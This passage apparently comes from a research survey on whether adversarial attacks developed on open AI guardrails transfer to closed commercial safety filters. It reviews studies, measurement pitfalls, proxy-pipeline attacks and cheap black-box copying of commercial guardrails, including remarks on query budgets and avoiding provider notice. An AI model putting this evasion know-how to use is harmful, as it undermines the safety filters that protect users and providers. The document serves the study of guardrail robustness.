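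Li then compared the attack with random edits of the same size. On the smart-device data, guided changes fooled one of the language models 60.7% of the time and random changes 45.2%, so about three quarters of the apparent transfer needed no source model. On the other dataset tested, the figures were 12.6% and 8.9%. When Li presented the same records to the model in a different text format, random changes did slightly better than guided ones on the first dataset and clearly better on the second. An outsider usually can't see which format a closed filter uses.

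In the worked example, if random edits get 10 of the 95 inputs past the target, the same subtraction leaves only about 9 of the 20 percentage points due to the source.

A guardrail test should count only changes from "flagged" to "cleared", but Li's main success rate counts any wrong label, including harmless traffic labeled as an attack and answers that match none of the labels. Li also gives a rate for attack traffic alone, which ranges from 39% to 78% across the five datasets, but this still includes cases where the model labeled one kind of attack as another.

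### What counts as getting through

The result of a transfer test depends on the target's threshold, which the provider of a closed filter may keep secret. Leong tested Llama Guard 3 on 50 altered prompts that had fooled a much smaller classifier, and it flagged all of them. The changes lowered some of its scores, one from about 0.99 to about 0.81, but none fell below the threshold. An operator who blocked only scores above 0.9 would have let that prompt pass. If Llama Guard also flagged all 50 original prompts, the result is compatible with a true transfer rate of up to 7.1%. If it flagged fewer of the originals, the upper limit is higher.

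When a closed filter returns only a label, testers can't see such near misses. They can roughly estimate its strictness by also submitting harmless texts and reporting how many it blocks. The source's threshold also affects measured transfer. Suya and colleagues found that an attack can transfer less well if it stops as soon as it fools the source, as in the linear example. Two tests of the same pair of classifiers can therefore give different results if one attacker stopped earlier.

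A provider can also change a closed filter during a test. If the tester submits the originals in March and the altered versions in May, an update in April could look like transfer or hide it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how researchers score attacks, used only models with public weights, partly for this reason and partly because sending harmful requests to proprietary services often led to suspended accounts. A suspension can bias the results, because the inputs submitted before it may differ from those not yet submitted.

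The altered input also has to keep its meaning, because an attacker could get any request past a filter by turning it into a question about the weather. Suppose people review the 95 altered inputs in the worked example without knowing which ones the target allowed, and find that 15 are no longer harmful, including 5 of the 19 that got through. Those 15 should be excluded, which lowers the transfer rate from 19/95 (20%) to 14/80 (17.5%).

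Li faced the same problem with traffic records. The study didn't check that an altered record still described a working attack, and some of the changes gave impossible values, such as a fraction of a packet. On one dataset, rounding these values to whole numbers had no measurable effect on the success rate for the smallest changes, but cut it by 22% to 26% for the larger ones.

Testers should also check the original prompts against the policy that the target enforces, because a filter that clears a harmless prompt is working correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had labelled as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, that seven were borderline, and that two were harmless.

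Finally, a test can measure whether the input passes the filter or whether the attacker gets a harmful answer from the whole system. Harmful answers are rarer, since the main model may refuse or another filter may block its reply. If the 19 inputs that pass the filter in the worked example produce only 6 harmful answers, the rate falls from 20% to 6%. Both rates are useful, but one study's filter-only rate can't be usefully compared with another's end-to-end rate.

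Measuring only one stage of a multi-stage system can also make the system look safer than it is. The jamming detector has a small first stage that passes suspicious signals to a more thorough second stage. With the largest changes, one attack got 57.9% of the signals of one type past the whole system, while fewer than 4.7% could fool the second stage. Bouferroum and colleagues regard the second stage as the real security boundary, arguing that a signal too weak to trigger the first is also too weak to do damage. That argument relies on the physics of radio, so it doesn't carry over to text. If a company forwards only suspicious messages to its better guardrail, a harmful message that fools the first guardrail never reaches the better one.

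### Errors by the AI judge

Researchers can read a filter's verdict directly, but they usually rely on another AI model, the judge, to decide whether the main model's answer is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. The raters saw the original request, not the version altered by the attack. On a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, four widely used judges did only slightly better than guessing.

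Judges may be wrong less than half the time in ordinary use, because the study included only answers that another AI judge had already scored as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The study does show that the "successes" in an automated test need human checking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of the judge's positives that people had confirmed. That attack generates many randomly varied prompts and keeps the best result, so it has many chances to get a false positive from the judge. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

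Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors. If α is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second.

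False alarms do the most harm when transfer is rare. With a true rate of 2%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures would report 6.7%, more than three times the truth. A tester who knows the judge's error rates on that particular target can work backwards:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Using a guardrail as the judge also creates a problem when the same guardrail is the source model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used Llama Guard 3 as one of its four judges, and Llama Guard 3 is a natural choice of source model. If a tester develops altered inputs on an open guardrail and then uses it to check whether they are still harmful, it will label them safe, because the attack was designed to produce that label. The tester would then discard every successful transfer as an input that had lost its original meaning.

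### Controls

A convincing test of transfer to a closed filter needs four comparisons, all run on the target over the same period.

- Unaltered inputs identify the natural misses. Submitting them again at the end shows whether the service has changed in the meantime.
- Random edits of the same size show how often any disturbance would have worked. This takes a larger sample than the worked example has. If the tester treats the 19 successes and the 10 as results from separate samples of 95, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20 percentage points, so the source may have contributed nothing. Roughly 220 inputs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.
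- The same attack without the source model shows what the attacker could have done anyway. The attacker makes the same kinds of change, but chooses them by hand or from the target's answers. Hackett and colleagues' test of Azure Prompt Shield included such a comparison.
- An equal query budget keeps that comparison fair. Every submission to the target counts, including those the attacker uses to pick the best candidate. If the attack with the source model uses 117 queries per input, the attack without it should get 117 as well.

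## Experiments between open guardrails

A tester who has the weights of two models can submit every original input to both, read every score and repeat the test without risking an account ban. But researchers have published few transfer tests between open guardrails, and most lack at least one of the four comparisons that a convincing test needs. Most of the reported transfer rates are below 15%. The main exceptions are rates of up to 42% on a set of hateful statements and 64% between two closely related chat models.

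### From toxicity classifiers to Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked four small toxicity classifiers and passed the altered texts to Llama Guard 2, Meta's guardrail from 2024. They built the four classifiers by training two compact text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, separately on Jigsaw, a collection of comments by Wikipedia users, and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. The attack used white-box access to each classifier to replace words until its label changed. It used no feedback from Llama Guard 2, so the test measured only transfer.

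They counted a transfer whenever Llama Guard 2 classified the original text correctly and the altered version wrongly.

| Source and its training data | Texts that fooled the source, of 7,400 | Transfer to Llama Guard 2, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 5,026 | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 2,415 | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 5,116 | 14.6% | 42.2% |
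| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 4,496 | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The rates for all texts count harmless comments that Llama Guard starts to flag and toxic ones that it clears equally. Only about 8% of the Jigsaw texts were toxic, as were about 11% of the ToxiGen texts that fooled BERT, so these overall rates mostly measure false alarms. The rates for toxic texts are a better measure of how often an attacker could evade a filter.

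For Jigsaw, however, the toxic-text rates are based on very few comments. Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the 583 toxic Jigsaw comments before any changes, so the attack could be tested on at most about 38. A rate of 26.3% therefore represents ten comments or fewer, and its 95% confidence interval is at least as wide as about 15% to 42%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to Llama Guard's policy. The policy has a category for hate, which matches ToxiGen, but none for the ordinary rudeness found in Jigsaw. They conclude that transfer depends on the dataset, not the architecture.

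The policy does explain why Llama Guard missed most of the toxic Jigsaw comments without any attack. But among the toxic texts that Llama Guard did flag, the rates were 19–26% for Jigsaw and 31–42% for ToxiGen. This difference is much smaller than the nearly fivefold one in the overall rates, and 38 comments are too few to establish it.

Among toxic texts in both datasets, attacks developed on BERT transferred about 1.4 times as often as those developed on RoBERTa. The difference may not come from the architectures themselves, because a BERT model proposed the replacement words for all four source models. Llama Guard 2 was the only target, so the study couldn't show whether the target's architecture affects transfer.

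Even without an attack, Llama Guard 2 classified only 68.5% of the ToxiGen texts correctly. Many of them probably scored close to its threshold, where almost any edit could change the classification. The attacks developed on BERT lowered its accuracy to 60.6%, a smaller drop than the transfer rate would suggest, so some of the edits apparently corrected its mistakes. Random edits might do the same, and without them as a control it is hard to say how much of the 31–42% transfer rate was due to developing the attacks on BERT.

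With white-box access to Llama Guard 2 itself, Furniturewala and Zubiaga succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen texts (80.45%). The guardrail must have misclassified some of these before the attack, since it originally classified only 69% of the 2,000 texts correctly. Even so, access to the target's own weights helped the attacker much more than access to a substitute's.

Leong also used a compact encoder as the source in a test on Llama Guard 3, and none of the altered prompts got through. The two results are compatible because Leong's attack added text to the prompt instead of replacing words, and at least one prompt started far above the threshold. Leong limits the conclusion to that kind of attack.

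Furniturewala and Zubiaga also looked for the part of each model that the attack exploited by switching off attention heads, the components that pass information between words, one at a time. The head that mattered most to the attack was the same in both BERT classifiers, although they were trained on different datasets. The two RoBERTa classifiers also shared a head, in a different position from BERT's. In Llama Guard 2, the most exploited head was in the second of 32 layers, whereas in the smaller models it was around the middle or later. Classifiers retrained from the same base may therefore keep the same weak point even if their training data differ. Trying one BERT classifier's attacks on the other would test this directly, but the transfer experiment had only Llama Guard as a target.

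### Image guardrails

Transfer between image guardrails was much rarer. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested four open guardrails that read a picture and a text prompt together: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. Its attack makes barely visible changes to harmless pictures to trigger false alarms, rather than helping harmful content evade detection. These false alarms would block legitimate requests and could disrupt a service.

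They sampled 100 photographs from each of two standard collections and kept the ones that Llama Guard 3 Vision considered safe. They then paired each photograph with ten realistic user requests that they had not used to develop the attack. With white-box access, the altered photographs set off the source guardrail 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but they set off the other guardrails only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Photographs altered to attack Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, triggered LLaVA-Guard 0.9% of the time and Qwen-Guard 3.7%. Unaltered photographs caused false alarms at most 0.4% of the time, so the attack had some effect on other models, though almost none at the lower end.

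The changes to the picture often still worked after it was compressed or smoothed. In a test with smaller changes, compression lowered the success rate on the source guardrail from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing lowered it to 61.4%. Switching to another guardrail lowered it far more.

Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the guardrails' vision encoders, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model. This fits Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that an altered image acts like a change to a model's internal representations, which is unlikely to transfer to another model. The attack's design also makes transfer less likely, because it works partly by making a harmless picture resemble unsafe ones inside the source guardrail's encoder. No two guardrails in the experiment shared an encoder, so the experiment couldn't show whether sharing one would restore transfer.

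Shi and colleagues regard the low rates as an advantage for the attacker. A company that wanted to sabotage a competitor could release the pictures publicly without setting off its own guardrail.

### Policy overlap and shared encoders

One study attributes transfer to policy overlap and the other to the encoder. These explanations could both be partly right, but the image results show that policy overlap alone isn't enough. Llama Guard 3 Vision and LLaVA-Guard both have categories for violence and sexual content, yet pictures developed on the first triggered the second less than 1% of the time. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard probably have even more similar policies, since Shi and colleagues cite the same work for both and describe their architectures as similar, but transfer between them was still below 4%.

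In the text experiments, different internals didn't always prevent transfer. BERT and Llama Guard 2 differ in size, design and tokenizer, but 42.2% of the toxic ToxiGen texts that Llama Guard had flagged got past it once an attack developed on BERT had altered them. Random edits might also have got some of those texts through, and Llama Guard was right to clear any that were no longer insulting after a word was replaced. Still, 42.2% is more than ten times the highest rate for images.

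The two explanations can both be right if they apply to different stages. An attack can only help inputs that the target would otherwise flag, and the target's policy determines which inputs those are. How the two models represent those inputs then affects how often the attack works.

The studies also differ in the direction of the error. A hateful statement that a guardrail barely flags can get through after a small change in its score, while a street photograph rated safe with high confidence needs a much larger change to be flagged. This may partly explain the low rates for images, in which case attacks that hide harmful pictures could transfer more often than attacks that cause false alarms.

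Training two encoders on each of two policies would produce four guardrails, enough to separate the explanations. Attacks should transfer better between guardrails that share only an encoder if the encoder matters more, and between those that share only a policy if the policy matters more. Neither study included such a set.

### Related and unrelated sources

The clearest evidence that it matters how closely the source and target models are related comes from chat models rather than classifiers. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) studied models trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents they read. They developed attacks on Llama 3 (2024) with a published defence called SecAlign, then tested them on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is Llama 3.1 with an improved version of the same defence.

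They developed a single piece of text using ten prompts and white-box access to the source and to intermediate versions saved during its defensive training. They then added this text, unchanged, to about 200 prompts and gave them to the target. The target followed the planted instruction 63.9% of the time (95% interval 57.2% to 70.2%). The same kind of attack succeeded on 75.3% of new prompts on the source itself, so most of its effect transferred to the target.

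A standard version of the attack, developed without the intermediate versions, had a 0% success rate on the target. It had also failed on every new prompt on the source, so this result is not evidence against transfer.

Attacks developed on Mistral and Qwen models also succeeded 0% of the time on the Meta target. Yang and colleagues could beat both source models, at least when they tailored the attack to individual prompts, so the sources don't explain the failure. They had also given both models SecAlign training, so a shared defence was not enough for transfer. The base model seems to have mattered more, but Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 also share a tokenizer that the other two models don't use, and the experiment didn't vary the tokenizer separately.

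The percentages don't apply to guardrails, because an attack succeeded here if a chat model began its reply with the word specified in the planted instruction, whereas an attack on a guardrail has to change a verdict. The contrast between related and unrelated sources is more likely to apply, because most guardrails are retrained language models, and many also give their verdict in the first word they produce. The attention heads shared by the toxicity classifiers support this, as does Wertheizer and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer more often between similar models within a family.

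The practical risk depends on whether the attacker knows which model a closed filter was built on. An attacker who knew it was Llama 3.1, for example, would know to develop attacks on an open guardrail built on the same model. Without that knowledge, an attacker could develop attacks on one open guardrail from each major model family and submit them all, which would take more queries, though perhaps not many more.

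### Transfer or a common weakness

An attack transfers when working on one guardrail helps the attacker find an input that also gets past another. An input that gets past both doesn't prove transfer, because the guardrails may share a weakness that the attacker could have found without the first one. The difference matters to a company thinking of publishing a guardrail, because keeping the weights private would hinder only attacks that depend on having them.

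*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) searched for attack prompts against seven defences around one language model, then tried 100 prompts from each search on every defence. The choice of search should affect success rates if each search exploits weaknesses specific to its source defence, but not if the defences share a weakness. The defence under test accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success rates, and the search that produced the prompts for 0.7%. Much of this pattern came from one guard model that blocked almost everything. Without it, the figures were 66.7% and 8.5%.

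The search against that guard model produced prompts that got past it only 3% of the time but succeeded 76% to 78% of the time against five of the other defences. The same prompts succeeded 78% of the time with no defence at all. The five defences were therefore stopping almost none of them, and the high success rates against those defences are not evidence of transfer. The figures come from a single run, and the main model had only weak safety training.

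In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 13 open guardrails and two set-ups of a general Mistral model, all from before 2025, on 100 plainly unsafe prompts. Adding a single token to a prompt deceived them 44.5% of the time on average. This well-known result doesn't show that the same token works on every model, because the attack chooses the token using the gradients of the model under attack, which implies a separate choice for each model. Bassani and Sanchez report no test of one model's token on another.

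The 44.5% is therefore an average of 15 white-box success rates, which range from 8% to 97%, and not a transfer rate. It also includes prompts the models would have missed without an attack, since on average they classified about 7% of the unaltered prompts as safe.

Another part of the same study is better evidence of a common weakness. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the 100 prompts by hand in indirect language and gave the same rewritten prompts to every model. Six of the models illustrate the range:

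| Guardrail | Missed, unaltered | Missed, reworded by hand | Missed, one token added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 6% | 13% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% | 54% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 39% | 78% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 97% |

Across all 15 models, the reworded prompts got through about 30% of the time. Making them required someone to rewrite 100 sentences, but no model weights, gradients or queries. An attack developed on an open guardrail would have to get through more often than these prompts did to show that using the guardrail had helped.

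Eleven of the 15 models missed 21% to 51% of the reworded prompts, but IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed only 3% to 9%.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found one general class of attack that got at least 93% of flagged items past each of five open guardrails, but chose the best version of the attack separately for each guardrail.

### How much guardrails differ

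Guardrails differ a great deal in which inputs they miss, so an attacker has reason to care which one a company uses. In Young's test of ten open guardrails on 935 harmful prompts, the share caught ranged from 4.5% for a community version of Llama Guard to 82.0% for Qwen3Guard.

Some of this range is due to models that failed to give a clear verdict. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2, for example, flagged 49.9% of the harmful prompts and explicitly passed 12.5%. For many of the rest, it apparently gave an answer that the test couldn't read as a verdict. Young found that it sometimes replied to the prompt instead of classifying it. If an operator blocked every message that didn't produce a verdict, the guardrail would catch many more harmful prompts.

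Young also counted 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten models got wrong, most of them role-play jailbreaks or harmful requests presented as research. If nearly all 291 were harmful, they made up 31% of the harmful prompts, about twice the 15% expected if the models had made errors independently at the rates Young measured. Some prompts are harder for any classifier, however, which may explain some of the overlap.

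The models' failures overlapped most on the prompts that Young wrote for the study. On 28 harmful requests presented as ordinary corporate business, the ten models gave wrong or unusable answers 96.8% of the time, and the best model caught only a quarter of the requests. On requests from a public benchmark, error rates ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across categories. The corporate prompts weren't developed on any of the models, so their success reflects a weakness the models share rather than transfer from one model to another.

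Models from the same developer can disagree. The small version of Llama Guard 3 caught 57.6% of the harmful prompts and the large version 21.8%, partly because the small one flagged more prompts of every kind. It correctly cleared only 64.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 97.3% for the large one. In Bassani and Sanchez's test, the small Granite Guardian 3 flagged every prompt written in a certain code, harmful or harmless, and the large one cleared them all. Neither model's verdicts appear to reflect what the prompts meant. An attacker who used the large model to predict the small one's verdicts on these prompts would have been wrong every time.

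The measured difference between two guardrails also depends on the conversations used to test them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on conversations that become harmful gradually. It measured the chance that a guardrail scores a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both guardrails were nearly perfect on synthetic conversations, but on conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. A transfer test that used only synthetic conversations would have missed this difference. It would also have found hardly any harmful conversations that the guardrails miss without an attack, which are the ones to exclude.

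These differences affect transfer results. A target that flags little, as with the Jigsaw comments, leaves few inputs for an attack to evade, so the sample may be too small to give a useful rate. A target that flags almost anything unusual, as Granite Guardian tends to, may resist transferred attacks because the altered inputs look odd, but it also blocks harmless messages with typing errors. After Bassani and Sanchez added typing errors to harmless prompts, the small Granite Guardian 3 flagged 40% to 62% of them, compared with 3% before.

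### From open pairs to closed filters

An advantage of experimenting with open models is that researchers can vary how closely the models are related. They can retrain one base model on two policies, or two base models on one policy, and see which change lowers the transfer rate more. Yang and colleagues came closest to this when they gave three different base models the same defence. Outsiders don't know a closed filter's base model or training data, so a tester who finds a transfer rate of 5% can't tell whether a better source model would have raised it to 60%.

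Proprietary filters closely related to open guardrails may be common in practice. Bassani and Sanchez found that, as of February 2025, the Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone for 56%. If a company runs those weights behind its own product, its filter is closed only in that customers can't see which model it is. The theory predicts the most transfer in this case.

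Experiments between open guardrails can't reproduce the data that a commercial provider collects. A company can train its classifier on real traffic, including attacks that its users have already tried. This may remove errors that all the open guardrails share, but it may also leave the classifier with errors of its own that tests on open guardrails would not reveal.

Commercial services may also use several layers, while every transfer test between guardrails described here targeted a single model. Suppose an attack gets past each of two classifiers 15% of the time. It would get past both about 2% of the time if their errors were independent, and 15% of the time if they had exactly the same weaknesses. Open guardrails made related errors in Young's test, so the rate for two similar layers would probably be between those figures. A low transfer rate between open models also doesn't set an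 upper limit for closed filters, because a cheap commercial filter could be weaker than the best open guardrail.

Neither of the two broad surveys of open guardrails included commercial services. Young left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's classifiers because the companies' terms of service restrict adversarial testing. Researchers can study such a classifier without breaking those terms by building a stand-in for it.

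## Experiments with stand-ins for a closed filter

A stand-in for a closed filter can be a proxy pipeline built from open parts or a copy trained on the closed system's outputs. To build a proxy, an attacker has to guess how the closed system works. Training a copy takes less guesswork but many more queries to the closed system.

### Practising on a proxy pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested a proxy pipeline. The researchers built both the proxy and the target. The target was an open chat model, Qwen3-14B, with one filter for the request and another for the answer. Both filters ran on Gemma 2, a general chat model from Google, with detailed instructions and worked examples of how to judge harm. The proxy's filters ran on Alibaba's Qwen3, with much simpler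 instructions. The proxy and target filters therefore had unrelated base models, although both used a general chat model to give a yes/no verdict.

The test requests came from a set of 179 that Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe in *ClearHarm*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, and asked it to leave out anything with a legitimate use. In older test sets, an attack can appear to work because it has made the request harmless. Their example is a request for a program that posts hate speech automatically, which is an ordinary programming question without the word "hate".

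The target was strong for its size. McKenzie and colleagues first tried a standard attack that rewords each request, with 40 attempts per request. The chat model alone gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests, but to none once the Gemma 2 filters were added. When open guardrails replaced those filters, the same attack succeeded 84% of the time against Llama Guard 4, 77% against Llama Guard 3 and 13% against ShieldGemma, which Google made by retraining the same Gemma 2 model.

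Part of that strength came from strict thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues set every pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most products. These requests included some that chat models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on everyday traffic might be lower. The Gemma 2 filters blocked any request scoring above about 0.05 and any answer scoring above about 0.01.

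They then compared the standard attack with one prepared on the proxy and one developed by querying the target.

| Attack | Feedback from the target during development | Success rate | Estimated computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rewording | None | 0% | Not given |
| Prepared on the proxy | Checks of the candidates on each filter | 33% | About $30 (15 GPU-hours) |
| Developed on the target | Whether it blocked each input, and which part did so | 71% | About $1,000 (507 GPU-hours) |

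In all three cases the attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and one harmful answer counted as a success. The cost estimates leave out what the team spent finding settings that worked.

### What the 33% measures

A success rate of 33% on 179 requests means about 59 successes, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 40%. This is the share of all requests attacked, whether or not the attack succeeded against the proxy, so it is not a transfer rate. *STACK* does not report the success rate on the proxy, which would be needed to estimate one.

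The 33% is also an end-to-end figure. An AI judge compared each answer with the original request, and only answers with the highest marks counted as successes. The share of requests that got past the filters at least once could therefore be much higher.

Unlike most transfer studies, the experiment also tested the reworded requests without the material developed on the proxy. They scored 0% on their own and 33% with that material, with 40 attempts in each case. This gain was larger than the one from using the open model in Hackett and colleagues' test of Azure Prompt Shield, though the starting rate there was much higher.

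The proxy may not deserve credit for all 33 points, however. McKenzie and colleagues ran the search ten times against each proxy filter, then chose the best results by testing them on the target's own filters. They did this to save time, and write that an attacker could instead test pairs of candidates on the complete system. But ten candidates for each filter make 100 possible pairs, and each test would reveal little. If every request were equally hard and every attempt independent, a 33% success rate over 40 attempts would mean a success rate of only about 1% per attempt:

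1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

An outsider who tried the best pair 40 times on one request would have a two-in-three chance of failing every time. Telling good pairs from bad ones could therefore take thousands of harmful requests to a service that may be monitoring for them. The selection step used the target, so the result falls between pure transfer and transfer-assisted search, although the paper's abstract presents it as evidence that attackers can design attacks with no access to the target. A control with random text of the same length would help interpret the result.

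The 71% attack needed far more feedback. Going by the published settings, each of the team's 20 runs against the request filter would have sent the target about 260,000 queries. On a commercial service, that traffic would matter more than the $1,000. Once an attacker has a good candidate from the proxy, each new request takes at most 40 queries, and McKenzie and colleagues consider this version less likely to attract attention.

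The team expects the transfer attack to fail against a filter that reads the answer while the chat model is still writing it, because the version of the attack needed for such a filter did not transfer in their tests. Developers have a reason to use these filters, which let them start showing users an answer before it is finished.

Still, an attack developed on Qwen3 worked on Gemma 2 despite very strict thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with the idea, which the SecAlign experiments might suggest, that attacks transfer only between models with the same base. Two possible reasons for the transfer are that both filters were general chat models answering much the same question, and that the team could pick the best of ten candidates. A filter trained on private data would be less like the proxy, and McKenzie and colleagues expect such training to reduce transfer. The target in their experiment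 had open weights and no private training data, so 33% is a poor estimate of the rate against a commercial filter.

### Copying a commercial system

In November 2025, Yao, Xia and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they had copied the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with only black-box access. They made the copy by training Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model, on each system's responses to several thousand jailbreaks and prompt injections. The abstract reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 and less than $85 in query fees.

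The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine areas of philosophy and ethics. It measures whether the copy gives similar answers to the original, but two chat models could agree on most of these questions and still block different requests. A general chat model might also score well before any copying, so the rate means little without the score of a Llama that hasn't been trained to copy the original.

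The answers themselves give a less flattering picture. Yao and colleagues had Llama Guard score the answers of the originals and the copies for toxicity, where lower is safer:

| System | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, copy | Injections, original | Injections, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

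The copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT on jailbreaks. The three copies scored closer to their originals on injections, and all three looked slightly safer than their originals when GPT-4o scored the injection results. A copy and its original could have identical average scores and still fail on different inputs.

Yao and colleagues also tested how well the copies told harmful inputs from harmless ones. The copies were right 84% to 90% of the time and missed 15% to 27% of the harmful inputs. These figures compare the copies' verdicts with the correct labels instead of the originals' verdicts, so they don't measure imitation either. In a section on "transferability", the researchers trained a copy on jailbreaks and tested it on injections, and vice versa. They didn't test whether inputs that evaded a copy also evaded the original, so the study provides no transfer rate.

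The experiment also did not isolate a filter. Each system returned a finished answer, so a refusal could have come from the chat model or from any separate filter. The copy also learned partly from scores that the commercial system gave to the copy's own answers, which depend on the chat model at least as much as on any filter. The result is better described as a copy of the whole product's safety behaviour.

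The distinction matters because a filter's share of the refusals can vary widely. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined pipelines made of open chat models and open guardrails, including Llama Guard 3, and sorted 100 responses in each condition by whether the guardrail had blocked the input or the chat model had refused. The percentages in the title are the guardrail's share of the refusals in different cases. Someone who trained a copy on refusals from a pipeline where that share was 0% would learn nothing about the guardrail. Attacks developed on the copy might then work against the chat model but fail to get past the filter.

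### Agreement and shared errors

A copy's fidelity is how closely its answers match the original's, whether or not those answers are correct, and it depends on the inputs. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) distinguishes copies that match the original on natural inputs from copies that also match it on adversarial ones, and credits the distinction to a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes that a copy can be accurate enough to be useful without reproducing the original's exact decision boundary.

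For example, suppose a closed filter is tested on 1,000 harmful messages and misses 50. A copy that flags all 1,000 agrees with the filter 95% of the time, but an attacker would learn nothing from it about the filter's gaps. Another copy, which misses the same 50 messages and 50 others, has the same 95% fidelity, yet half of the messages that evaded it would also evade the filter.

Whether real copies pick up their originals' errors depends on the errors and on the training inputs. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) planted special answers to unusual inputs in a classifier, so that the owner could recognise a stolen model. It then trained new models from scratch on the classifier's labels for ordinary inputs, and these copies didn't inherit the planted answers. The classifier was of a different kind from a guardrail, and the test was hard because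 nothing in the ordinary data pointed towards the planted answers. Errors that come from fragile features of ordinary data should be easier to inherit.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) provide evidence for that in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. Using open chat models from 2024, they trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The imitator never saw how the original responded to anything harmful. To keep it from forgetting how to refuse, they added 5,120 of the imitator's own refusals to the training data.

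The experiment used three pairs of models from different families, with one model in each pair trained to imitate the other's ordinary behaviour. In every pair, the imitator's internal representations became more like the original's. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Existing jailbreaks that worked well on the imitator then succeeded more often on the original, as did new attacks developed with white-box access to the imitator. By learning the original's ordinary behaviour, the imitator had also acquired some of its weaknesses.

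Wertheizer and colleagues saw no link between similarity and transfer when they compared existing models from different families. Angell and colleagues made models more similar and saw transfer rise, which is better evidence of cause and effect, although it comes from only three pairs.

Closed filters are harder to copy this way. A chat model's answer to a harmless question runs to many words, and each of them tells the imitator something. A filter that returns only "allowed" or "blocked" gives at most one bit of information per query, and much less if the answer is predictable. If it clears 99% of harmless messages, the average information in each verdict on such a message is

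−0.99 × log₂(0.99) − 0.01 × log₂(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits

Someone copying a filter therefore has to send messages that it might block, which a provider is more likely to notice than harmless questions.

In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) measured agreement and shared errors in the same experiment. They used white-box access to five open chat models from 2023 and 2024 to try to approximate the part of each model that decides whether to refuse. They built each approximation from the model's own first layers and a small added classifier, which they trained to predict the model's refusals. They tested the approximations on 1,040 prompts from one collection and 1,000 from another, half of them harmful.

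Copies with only 20% of a model's layers agreed well with the full model on ordinary prompts, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed refusals and false alarms) above 80%. Copies needed more layers to make the same errors as the full model. When the team altered prompts to fool the full model and tried them on the copies, the transfer rate levelled off only once a copy had at least half the layers, at above 70% in most settings and above 95% for Llama 2.

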